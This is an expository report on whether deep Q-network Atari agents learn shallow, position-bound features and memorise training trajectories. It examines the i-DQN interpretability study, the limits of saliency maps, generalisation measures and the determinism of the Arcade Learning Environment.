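# Shallow features and memorised trajectories in deep Q-learning agents

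## How does a deep Q-network learn, and what would overfitting mean for it?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by estimating how much reward will follow each available action. It uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the rewards its actions bring, without a person labelling the right answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games, with screen pixels as input, and it outscored an expert human player on three. DeepMind extended the method to 49 games in 2015, and DQN has been a standard reference point since.

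Researchers later found agents whose play broke down after changes that a human player would barely notice. A high score may therefore not show that an agent has learned how the game works, for example that the paddle has to be under the ball. One explanation is that the network had fitted its responses to particular screen positions and sequences of play that occurred in training. Assessing this explanation requires knowing what the network computes, where its data come from, and what "overfitting" can mean for this kind of learner.

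### One game of Breakout

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. One game, from the first ball to the loss of the last life, is an *episode*. At each step the agent receives the current *state* (in practice, the last few screens), takes an *action* such as moving the paddle left, and receives a *reward*, which is the change in score. Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, so that any gain in score counted as 1 and any loss as −1. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode.

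Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount* γ is slightly less than 1. At γ = 0.99, a brick that breaks immediately adds 1 to the current return, while one that breaks a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37.

Q-learning, the older algorithm inside DQN, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action: the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. After each step it corrects one estimate. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, give the rule for this correction, which amounts to

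$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, y is the target, and α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the agent moves the paddle left, a brick breaks (reward 1), and the best estimate in the next state is 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the old estimate for that move was 8, the error is 2.9, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 8.29. Only the 1 in that target came from the game. The other 9.9 came from the agent's own estimates, which is why the field calls it a *bootstrapped target*. (Had the episode ended on that step, the target would have been 1 and nothing more.)

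In a table of estimates, correcting the estimate for one state has no effect on any other state. Mnih and colleagues rejected a table for Atari because it does not generalise and a game has far too many states to visit one by one. They used a neural network instead. One set of weights, θ, produces the estimates for every state, so a correction in one state also changes the estimates in others. In a sense, this report is about whether those changes are in the right direction.

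The DQN loss is the average squared error between target and estimate:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

In the Breakout example the squared error is 8.41, and gradient descent adjusts the weights a little to shrink it.

D is the *replay buffer*, a store of the agent's recent steps. In the 2013 experiments it held the last million frames, and each update drew 32 steps from it at random. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would repeatedly push the weights in the same direction. The agent's policy also affects the data it learns from. If moving left currently looks best, the new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and when the preference switches to the right, the data do too. Random draws from a large buffer damp this feedback loop by averaging over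 many past versions of the policy. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the company's own account of the 2015 system, reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the network that supplies the next-state estimate. The 2015 version added this copy and updates it only at intervals, because otherwise every correction to the network would immediately change the target too.

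The agent also has to try different actions, so it uses *epsilon-greedy* exploration. It takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of ten million training frames, kept it at 0.1 for the rest of training, and used 0.05 for testing.

### From four frames to action values

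An Atari screen is 210 × 160 pixels, in colour. The 2013 system converts it to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84. It then stacks the last four of these frames, because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is travelling.

The first layer slides 16 small filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, across the stack in strides of 4 and produces 16 maps of 20 × 20 numbers. The second layer slides 32 filters of 4 × 4 across those maps in strides of 2, which gives 32 maps of 9 × 9. These two layers are convolutional, meaning that each filter applies the same weights at every position. Next comes a fully connected layer of 256 units, each of which takes its own weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers in the maps. All three layers set negative results to zero. A final layer turns the 256 numbers into one value per action, so a single pass through the network prices every available move. (The 2015 network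 has a third convolutional layer, and later experiments mostly use that version.)

A *feature* is any quantity the network computes from the screen on the way to those values. The 256 numbers in the last hidden layer matter most. Call them h(s). Each action value is just a weighted sum of them:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

Two screens that produce the same h(s) therefore get the same action values, whatever else differs between them.

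Convolutional filters treat all parts of the screen alike, but the fully connected layer has a separate weight for each cell of the 9 × 9 grid, and it holds about 98% of all the weights in the 2013 network. Training can therefore easily produce a unit that responds to a ball in one particular cell and a paddle in another. If raw positions predict the return well enough on the states in the buffer, the loss does not require a unit that computes the distance between paddle and ball. A unit that responds only to positions is a *shallow feature*, meaning one that depends on surface details and leaves out relations between objects. "Shallow" here does not refer to the number of layers. The design permits such features, but this does not show that trained networks have them.

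An agent can reach a high training score using very little of the screen. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an example, though its agents were not DQNs. In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, an agent that received only the scoreboard and timer as input reached the same training reward as one that received the full picture. The game is deterministic enough that the scoreboard and timer track progress through the level. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised performance on unseen levels by 10%. These displays are a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right.

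### What there is to overfit

In supervised learning, a simple test for overfitting is to compare a model's loss on the labelled examples it was trained on with its loss on examples held back from training. Very little of this test applies to a DQN.

The agent generates its own training data. Mnih and colleagues point out that supervised learning fixes its targets before training begins, while the targets in Q-learning depend on the network's weights. The inputs also depend on the weights, since a small change in them can send the agent into quite different parts of the game. Mnih and colleagues kept something like a held-out set, made up of states that a random policy had collected before training, and tracked the highest predicted value on those states. This value rose smoothly while the actual scores fluctuated. The true values of the states were unknown, so the rise shows that the estimates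 grew but not whether they were accurate.

Then there is the benchmark. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers customarily trained and tested agents in the same environments. They suspected that this was why deep reinforcement learning made so little use of regularisation, the standard family of remedies for overfitting: a remedy has no visible benefit when the test set is the training set. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the missing quantity, the *generalisation gap*, as the policy's average return under training conditions minus its average return under test conditions:

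$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

C is a set of contexts, where a context is whatever determines the version of the game, such as the random seed that generates a level. The usual Atari benchmark uses the same contexts for training and testing, so the gap is zero even for an agent that has memorised everything.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses of the gap. A policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. The size of the gap means little if the test levels are harder than the training levels or give rewards on a different scale. They recommend judging agents first by test return and using the gap as a supplement. It also helps to report the *random floor*, the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels under the same test code. Without it, a reader cannot tell an agent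 that plays less well from one that plays no better than chance.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) argues that a low loss is poor evidence of accurate value estimates. The Bellman error is the mismatch between an estimate and its bootstrapped target, and it can be tiny while the estimates are far off. Suppose every estimate is 10 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is then 9.9 too high, so the mismatch is only 0.1 except at the end of an episode. The paper reports that methods which minimise this error directly, on data from another policy, reached nearly zero Bellman error but had large value errors, even on the state-action pairs in their dataset. (DQN, with its separate target network, minimises it only indirectly.) Adding 10 to every action value also leaves the greedy action unchanged, so inaccurate values need not mean bad play, and quality of play has to be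 measured separately from both the loss and the accuracy of the values.

Much of the literature uses "overfitting" to mean a rise in this same error, also known as temporal-difference (TD) error, on held-out steps from the same game or task. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) measured it that way and found that sampling from a replay buffer gave the lowest error on the agent's current states. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) identified high validation error as the main obstacle to learning from limited data, in simulated control tasks rather than Atari. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) calls the effect "TD-overfitting" and traces it partly to the moving targets. A network could have low error on held-out steps and still fail as soon as someone moves the bricks. The textbook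 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other things an agent can overfit to, including map layouts, simulator bugs and the details of a reward scheme. The term is therefore ambiguous unless a writer specifies what the agent has overfitted to.

### A failed policy, failed features, or a memorised trajectory

The 2013 agent averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for the human expert and 1.2 for random play. Breakout has a built-in mode that hides the bricks until the ball strikes them. In a hypothetical test, an experimenter switches a trained agent to this mode without further training, and its average drops to 40.

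The drop supports only the claim that the policy fails in a new condition, and even that claim needs a control. If an agent trained from scratch in the hidden-brick mode also scores about 40, the mode is harder and the original agent does as well there as one trained for it. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) gives the general form of the test, which is to run the trained policy while changing what it observes (as hiding the bricks does), how the game responds, what the game rewards or which actions take effect.

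The claim that *the features fail to transfer* is a different one, and testing it takes more training. The experimenter can freeze the hidden layers, attach a fresh output layer and train only that layer in the new mode. If the score recovers, the 256 features contained the information the new mode requires, and the problem was in the weights that convert them into action values. If the frozen features do no better than those of an untrained network, they have failed to transfer. Farebrother and colleagues similarly separate the two questions, first testing the policy without further training and then reusing its layers as a starting point for more training. Because this training also changes the features, an improvement shows that the old weights were a good starting point, which is a weaker result than success with frozen layers.

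Testing whether an agent has memorised trajectories requires looking at its actions rather than its scores. One test is to record an ordinary episode, then repeat it with a change that matters, such as the ball coming down on the other side. Another is to start the agent in a state its own policy never reaches. A memorising agent would send the paddle to where the ball used to land. If the paddle jitters or jams in a corner instead, the score may fall just as far, but the network is producing poor values for unfamiliar screens rather than replaying an old trajectory.

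An agent can also memorise a game without its score dropping. If the game unfolds identically every time, a fixed list of moves can earn the maximum score on every run. Mnih and colleagues raised this objection in 2013 against a rival evolutionary method, whose results relied on finding one deterministic sequence that exploited the game. They judged such strategies unlikely to survive random disturbances, so they compared only the two methods' single best episodes. They argued that their own agent, which took random actions 5% of the time during tests, "must therefore generalize across a wide variety of possible situations". This is a reasonable argument that the agent had not memorised a rigid list of moves, but it is much weaker at ruling out a network that has fitted responses to a broad band of states around its usual route, since one random move in twenty may never carry it outside that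 band.

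## What do a Q-network's features represent when they are made visible?

Researchers cannot tell from scores what a DQN's network responds to, so some have tried to examine its features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a linear output layer cannot recover information that its features leave out. For example, if none of the 256 numbers in h(s) depends on whether a pellet lies beside the player, no choice of output weights can make the agent turn towards the pellet.

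A Q-network's features are unlabelled numbers, and most tools for interpreting them are *local*, meaning that they mark the parts of a single screen that influenced the output. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) wanted a *global* account of what the network responds to across all screens. They built a modified DQN, instead of analysing a finished one, so that they could turn its internal reference points back into pictures. They concluded that the features were "extremely shallow" and that the agent could easily overfit to trajectories from training. Their tests give some support to the conclusion about trajectories, but the conclusion about features goes well beyond their evidence.

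### A Q-network with a lookup table inside

The modified network is the i-DQN, short for "interpretable DQN" and unrelated to iterated Q-learning, a later method with the same abbreviation. It computes h(s), called the *embedding*, in the same way as any other DQN. It then compares the embedding with a small store of *keys* instead of passing it to the usual output layer. Each action has 20 keys, each a list of 256 numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Each key is paired with a fixed *value*, which is a possible return. The program draws 20 values at random between −25 and 25 before training and uses the same 20 for every action.

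To price an action, the network takes the dot product of the embedding with each of that action's keys, which is large when the two point the same way. A softmax turns these 20 results into weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the action's Q-value is the weighted average of the fixed values. With k for a key and v for its value,

$$w_i^a(s)=\frac{\exp\left(h(s)\cdot k_i^a\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(h(s)\cdot k_j^a\right)},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i^a(s)\,v_i$$

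If an action has only three keys, with values of −10, 0 and 20, and the current screen gives them weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the estimate is −1 + 0 + 14 = 13. An ordinary DQN would output only the 13, but here the weights also show that the estimate combines a likely return of 20 with a small chance of losing 10.

The spread of the weights gives a measure of uncertainty, the standard deviation:

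$$U(s,a)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^a(s)\,v_i^2-Q(s,a)^2}$$

In the example, the average of the squared values is 0.1 × 100 + 0.7 × 400 = 290 and the square of the average is 169, so U, the square root of the difference, is 11. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the two terms, which would require the square root of −121.) During training the agent picks the action with the highest Q + 0.01 × U, so it slightly favours actions whose outcome is uncertain. The bonus is tiny, at most 0.25, because all values lie between −25 and 25 and U therefore cannot exceed 25. Multipliers of 0.1 and 0.001 gave similar scores, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributes.

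The idea of a store of keys comes from *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), which describes an agent with one such memory per action. That agent writes a new key after every lookup, and by Annasamy and Sycara's account its memory can cover up to half a million recent states, too many for a person to look through. The i-DQN stores only 20 keys per action, or 180 in a game with nine actions, so each key has to represent a group of states. The key for "right, return of 25" should lie near the embeddings of all the screens on which the network predicts a return of 25 for moving right.

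Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit. A key is a point in the embedding space that the network uses for comparison, rather than a feature, so a picture of a key is only indirect evidence about what the convolutional layers compute.

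### Four losses

The network trains on a weighted sum of four losses. The first, the Bellman loss, is the ordinary DQN loss.

The distributional loss applies the same idea to the weights. The next state's best action has its own 20 weights, which amount to a probability distribution over returns. The program multiplies each value by the discount and adds the reward, so with a reward of 1 a return of 20 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. As 20.8 is not one of the fixed values, the program has to share its weight between values that are. (If the neighbouring values were 20 and 25, the usual method would give 84% of the weight to 20 and 16% to 25.) The result is a target distribution p, and the loss is its cross-entropy with the current weights:

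$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distrib}}=-\sum_i p_i\,\log w_i^a(s)$$

The printed equation leaves out the logarithm. This must be a slip, because Annasamy and Sycara call the expression a cross-entropy, and minimising it as printed would put all the weight on the single most likely return instead of matching the distribution.

The reconstruction loss makes the pictures possible. A second network, the *decoder*, takes the embedding and tries to redraw the screen from it, and the loss is half the squared difference between the drawing and the real screen. Finally, the diversity loss stops the network from using the same few keys for everything. It compares the weights for every pair of screens in a training batch and penalises overlap, and it also penalises any screen whose weight is spread over several keys. (With 32 screens to a batch and only 20 keys, some overlap is inevitable, so this loss can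 never reach zero.)

Annasamy and Sycara gave the Bellman and distributional losses a weight of 1, the reconstruction loss 0.05 and the diversity loss 0.01. The small reconstruction weight traded some image quality for a higher score. In Ms Pacman, raising it to 0.5 or 5 produced better images but roughly halved the score, from 6,132 to 3,245 and 3,013 respectively, so an embedding that reconstructs the screen well is apparently not the best one for playing.

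The reconstruction loss also makes it harder to draw conclusions about shallow features. A decoder can redraw an object in the right place only if the embedding records where the object is. This loss, which an ordinary DQN lacks, therefore encourages the i-DQN to store raw screen positions, so finding them in its embedding is not very surprising.

### The training scores

An agent that plays badly everywhere tells nobody much about memorisation, so Annasamy and Sycara first had to show that the i-DQN could play. They trained it on eight games for 10 million frames each, about 46 hours of play, alongside their own implementation of Double DQN. (Double DQN is a common variant that picks the next action with one copy of the network and prices it with the other, which reduces overestimates.) They also quoted published scores for agents that had trained for up to 200 million frames. Four of the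 games give the general picture:

| Game | i-DQN, 10M frames | Double DQN, 10M frames | Double DQN, up to 200M frames | Distributional DQN, up to 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 6,132 | 2,251 | 2,711 | 3,769 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 754 | 1,683 | 3,938 |
| Venture | 985 | 71 | 98 | 1,107 |
| Space Invaders | 979 | 563 | 2,526 | 6,869 |

At equal budgets the i-DQN did better in all eight games. However, the figures overstate its performance because each is the average of the best results from three runs. Scores fluctuate widely in training, so a run's peak is usually higher than the level at which it settles. The comparison with the published agents, on the other hand, puts the i-DQN at a disadvantage, since they had up to twenty times as much experience.

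The Ms Pacman agent was good by the standards of its time, but the Space Invaders agent scored about a seventh of what a distributional DQN achieves with a full training budget. Poor play in general could therefore explain any failures by the Space Invaders agent in the tests that follow.

### Turning keys into pictures

After training, one can feed a key to the decoder in place of an embedding and look at the image it produces. Annasamy and Sycara call this inverting the key. The explanation is global because it requires no game screen as input.

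In Ms Pacman, the player steers a yellow figure through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. For each action, the key with a value of 25 produced an image of the maze with yellow blobs in several places. Annasamy and Sycara hypothesised that the blobs mark positions of Pacman that the network had memorised. If Pacman were at one of the blobs in the image for "right", the agent would move right and expect a return of 25. They found screens from actual play that fitted this hypothesis. In Space Invaders, where the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen and shoots at a formation of alien ships, the images seemed to show particular combinations of gun and ship positions from training.

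The pictures depend heavily on the decoder. The decoder was trained only on embeddings of real screens, never on keys, so each picture is an extrapolation. The clearest pictures belonged to common actions. For the same game, a different type of decoder, a variational autoencoder, gave sharper images with one setting and images with almost no objects with another. Annasamy and Sycara also moved step by step from a key to the embedding of a real screen, decoding each point on the way. Most points gave recognisable images, but the shapes and colours near the key were not always clear.

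Even a perfect decoder would leave the blobs ambiguous. Suppose a key stood for a relation, such as "there is a pellet just to the right of Pacman, wherever Pacman is". A decoder has to draw Pacman somewhere, and one trained to minimise squared error tends to draw a faint Pacman in each likely position, which would produce a maze with several yellow blobs. A key that held a list of memorised positions could produce the same image, so the image does not distinguish between the two main hypotheses here.

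The label "25" is also a problem because it may cover a wide range of returns. The network's output is a weighted average of values capped at 25, so it can never exceed 25. According to the paper's list of settings, the agent trained on raw scores, without DQN's usual clipping. A pellet in Ms Pacman is worth 10 points, so eating three on consecutive steps gives a return of 29.7, which is more than the network can output. If the list is right, the keys at 25 cover every situation worth 25 points or more, from a few pellets to a whole maze of them, and we should expect their pictures to show Pacman in many places.

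### Do the pictures predict the agent's moves?

Annasamy and Sycara devised a good check of the pictures. If the agent works by matching the screen against memorised layouts, a program that matches the screen against the pictures should choose the same moves. They decoded all the keys into pictures, measured the cosine similarity between each picture's pixels and those of the current screen, turned the similarities into weights with a softmax, and used these weights to choose an action in the usual way. The *agreement score* is the percentage of steps on which this program and the agent chose the same action, averaged over five episodes.

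On full-size colour screens of Ms Pacman, the best decoder reached 31% agreement and the other three reached 17% to 30%. On the small greyscale screens that DQN agents normally receive, agreement ranged from 11% to 20%. Random choice among nine actions would give about 11%. Annasamy and Sycara wrote that agreement of 80 to 90% would have suggested that the network was memorising configurations of objects. The results did not meet that standard, so they did not confirm the hypothesis. Annasamy and Sycara suggested that the decoder's difficulty with unseen keys might explain the gap.

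Chance is also too low a baseline, because the Ms Pacman agent used its actions very unevenly. Three of the nine (right, down-left and up-left) made up nearly 65% of its moves, so a program that always chose the most common one would match the agent on more than 20% of steps. None of the greyscale results beats this, and the best colour result beats it by ten points at most.

A low score is not evidence against memorisation either, because the matching is crude. Most of the pixels in a Ms Pacman screen belong to the maze, which looks the same in every picture, and very few belong to Pacman. The cosine similarities must therefore be close together, and a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 gives no key more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. An agent could consult a list of memorised positions at every step and still get a poor agreement score. The pictures suggested a hypothesis,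 but this check on them was uninformative, so the argument depends on the behavioural tests.

### An extra pellet and an upside-down formation

The pictures suggested that the Ms Pacman agent had memorised Pacman's positions, so Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right next to a path the agent had followed in training. They had to create this situation through human play because the game software did not let them edit a state directly. The agent did not collect the pellet and continued with the actions it had performed in training. Its attention weights showed high confidence at first, which Annasamy and Sycara took as a sign that the embedding had probably not registered the pellet.

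The Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left. In training, this cleared a roughly triangular group of ships and took the agent to the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

In both cases the agent repeated its old routine after a relevant change, which indicates a memorised trajectory rather than confusion. The supplement has more cases from Ms Pacman in which the agent leaves a pellet behind or repeats old action sequences. One of them comes from a Double DQN, so the i-DQN's unusual design cannot fully explain this behaviour.

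It is harder to conclude from this that the features are shallow. An agent can ignore a pellet because no feature registers it, or because a feature registers it but the later stages give that feature too little influence. Distinguishing the two requires testing the embedding, for example by training a simple classifier to detect the extra pellet from h(s) alone. If the classifier succeeds on new positions, the embedding contained the information and the agent failed to use it. Even sharply peaked attention weights cannot settle this, because they only show which keys the embedding was closest to.

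The ceiling of 25 could be an even simpler explanation. If moving straight on and turning towards the pellet are both worth more than 25, the network cannot represent the difference between them properly, whatever its features contain. The agent's high score suggests that its estimates still ranked moves fairly well, so this cannot be true everywhere. Passing a single pellet may not be a mistake if there is more to gain elsewhere or a ghost is near. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare the return from the detour with the return from the old path.

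Annasamy and Sycara also merged four Ms Pacman training screens on which the agent chose four different actions. They kept the brightest value of each pixel, which gave a screen with several Pacmans. The attention weights were high for all four actions, and a map of the pixels that mattered for each action highlighted nearly the same region as in the original screen. They took this as a sign that each key responds to Pacman's presence in certain regions without modelling how objects relate. The result is suggestive, and it is better evidence about the features than the pellet example. But the game can never produce such a screen, and Annasamy and Sycara themselves called it probably meaningless. A network that did compute the relation between Pacman and the nearest pellet might also respond strongly for all four actions when shown four Pacmans.

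All these cases share two limits. First, Annasamy and Sycara picked them by hand after watching the agent and looking for likely weak points, which is a good way to find failures but can't show how common they are. Estimating a rate would require placing extra pellets at many randomly chosen places, over many episodes, along with a control change that should not matter. Second, training lasted only ten million frames, and the replay buffer was unusually small. It held 10,000 steps, about eleven minutes of play, whereas the 2013 DQN kept a million frames. An agent that always learns from its last eleven minutes might well come to depend on its current route. Annasamy and Sycara suggested more generally that training gives a network no incentive to learn relations between objects if situational features are enough, but their experiments did not test this.

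### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Most attempts to make an agent's features visible have used *saliency maps*, heatmaps laid over the screen that mark the regions the output depends on. Annasamy and Sycara made some of these too. Their version blurs a small patch around the pixel (x, y) and measures how far the Q-value moves:

$$S(s,a,x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(s_{\text{blurred at }x,y},\,a)-Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

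If blurring the ball in Breakout lowers the value of moving left from 13 to 9, the saliency at the ball is 8, half the square of the change. Other methods produce a similar saliency map by using the network's gradients or by masking whole objects.

A map like this can show that the output depends on the ball and the paddle, but not how. It will highlight both objects whether the network computes the distance between them or has stored a thousand pairs of positions. This is a severe limitation for the question of shallow features, because the dispute is about which of these the network does.

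Researchers have often read too much into saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on the maps. One claim was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and another was that a Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. Forty of the claims included an explanation of the behaviour, but in only 3 cases did researchers run a further experiment to check it. Two of those three experiments were the tests with the extra pellet and the inverted ships. Annasamy and Sycara's tests, whatever their weaknesses, were well above the standard of the field.

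Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims using re-implementations of Atari games that let them edit the state directly. Their agents used A2C, which learns a policy alongside a value estimate and does not use Q-learning. The first claim was that agents in Breakout learn to aim at tunnels, which they dig through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps had encouraged this idea because the tunnel lights up in them. If the claim were true, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, the patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the map. The network's response depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, as a shallow feature would, though the experiment covered only one trained agent and did not use DQN.

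The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms Pacman. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, so Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways: they froze it, made it count down, randomised it or reset it every so often. The agent's return fell, most of all when the score no longer changed in an orderly way. This fits the idea that the score had become a shortcut, as the scoreboard had in Sonic the Hedgehog. Yet the saliency maps looked nearly the same in every condition, even when the agent soon died, so the maps alone would not have revealed the failure. The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Distance and saliency had no consistent relation over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect, although the claim had looked right by eye.

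Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but poor as explanations. One problem is that blurring a patch creates a screen the game could never produce, and nobody knows how the network ought to respond to it. A bigger problem is that nobody has independent knowledge of the network's true mechanism to check an explanation against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that an explanation of a deep network can therefore be plausible and wrong without anyone being able to tell. They describe an earlier experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor closely related to the one in the Atari console. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have now rebuilt the console in software so that gradient-based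 explanation methods can run on it, which would let researchers test a method on a complicated system whose workings they know completely. Such tests could show which methods deserve trust, but researchers would still not know the true mechanism of a trained DQN.

### From single pictures to measurements

More recent work averages saliency over many agents and screens, rather than relying on a single striking picture, and checks the averages against behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. DQN and QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a distribution of returns) are Q-learning methods, while A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. All the agents had the same network architecture.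 Beylier and colleagues added up the saliency that fell on each object in a fixed set of 50 screens and tracked each object's share through training. Fixing the screens answers the objection that saliency maps mostly reflect the size and contrast of objects, because any change in the shares must then come from the weights.

In Breakout, saliency in all four algorithms first moved away from the bricks and the score and towards the ball and the paddle, before the agents' returns had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of saliency then climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents performed as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above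 the bricks, which had little saliency for any of the agents, had no measurable effect.

This is stronger evidence than the blobs in Ms Pacman, because the maps led to a prediction that could have failed, with other algorithms and other objects as controls. Three other saliency methods gave the same overall pattern. Weak play does not explain the failures with recoloured bricks, since QR-DQN failed despite scoring about 400, as much as A2C and PPO (DQN scored about 200). The colour of a brick does not affect where the paddle should go, so the two Q-learning methods had learned something tied to surface appearance. However, the recolouring test covers only Breakout. In Ms Pacman and Space Invaders, Beylier and colleagues found that the saliency shares differed between algorithms but did not test the consequences. A failure with recoloured bricks also does not show that an agent is replaying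 old trajectories.

Beylier and colleagues attribute Q-learning networks' heavy dependence on the bricks partly to the replay buffer. Another reason may be that a Q-network has to predict returns, and the number of bricks left is very useful for predicting how many points are still to come, though of little use for deciding whether to move left or right. This can't fully explain the dependence, because A2C and PPO also train a value estimate on the same layers and yet show little saliency on the bricks.

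Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this tension between predicting returns and choosing actions without using pictures. They studied PPO and related methods, which have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates values. These are not Q-learning methods, but the critic's job resembles half of a Q-network's. The actor and critic can share their hidden layers or have separate ones. Garcin and colleagues measured how much information the features Z carry about which training level L the agent is in, using the mutual information I(Z; L), which is zero when the features carry no information about the level. In PPO agents on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, the separate critic's features carried 35% more information about the level than shared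 features did, and the separate actor's carried 20% less.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It should reject defective parts. It could instead learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 the triangle is the one to reject. That rule is perfect in training and useless elsewhere. Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such knowledge can cost:

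$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where |L| is the number of training levels, Z_A stands for the actor's features, and D limits how large the returns can be. If the actor's features contain nothing about the level, the gap cannot be above zero, and four times as many levels halve the limit for the same amount of information. Because it is only an upper limit, features full of level-specific detail make a large gap possible without guaranteeing one.

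If the same holds for Q-learning, a DQN is at a disadvantage because it has no separate actor whose features could drop the details of particular levels. The same network predicts the return and chooses the action. Garcin and colleagues did not measure a Q-network, so this is a conjecture, but the same measurements on a DQN's 256 features could test it.

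## Why can a high training score hide memorised play?

Annasamy and Sycara's agents scored well but still repeated old routines when something relevant changed. Their scores could not have shown this, because an Atari game in an emulator normally starts in the same state every time and always responds the same way to the same actions. An agent can therefore earn a perfect score by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, without using what is on the screen.

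An invented game has a screen five columns wide and a paddle that starts in column 3. Three balls fall one after another, always in columns 5, 2 and 4. Each ball takes ten steps to land, and each catch earns a point. A *tracking agent* moves the paddle towards the ball's column. A *list agent* ignores the screen and plays 30 stored actions: right twice and wait eight steps, left three times and wait seven, right twice and wait eight. A *table agent* looks up the positions of the ball and paddle in a table, which holds the correct move for every paddle position when the ball is in column 5, 2 or 4. The table has no entries for balls in columns 1 and 3, because none fell there in training.

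All three agents score 3 out of 3 in every game, but only the tracking agent could cope with a ball in column 1. The list agent's policy is *open-loop*, meaning that the screen doesn't affect its actions, while the other two agents have *closed-loop* policies. The usual safeguards in Atari research mainly guard against open-loop play. A DQN reads the screen, so if it has memorised anything, it probably resembles the table agent.

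Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* why this problem hardly arose for human players. Programmers commonly used a number generator that advanced once per frame, starting at the title screen, so each game differed depending on how long the person waited before starting. A program that always starts after the same delay gets the same game each time.

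### The Brute

Most researchers connect agents to Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute, which is built to exploit the ALE's determinism. The Brute stores every history it has visited in a tree. Each node records what happened after each action the agent tried there, and because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to know the result exactly. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best trajectory so far and follows it, occasionally taking a random action in search of a better one.

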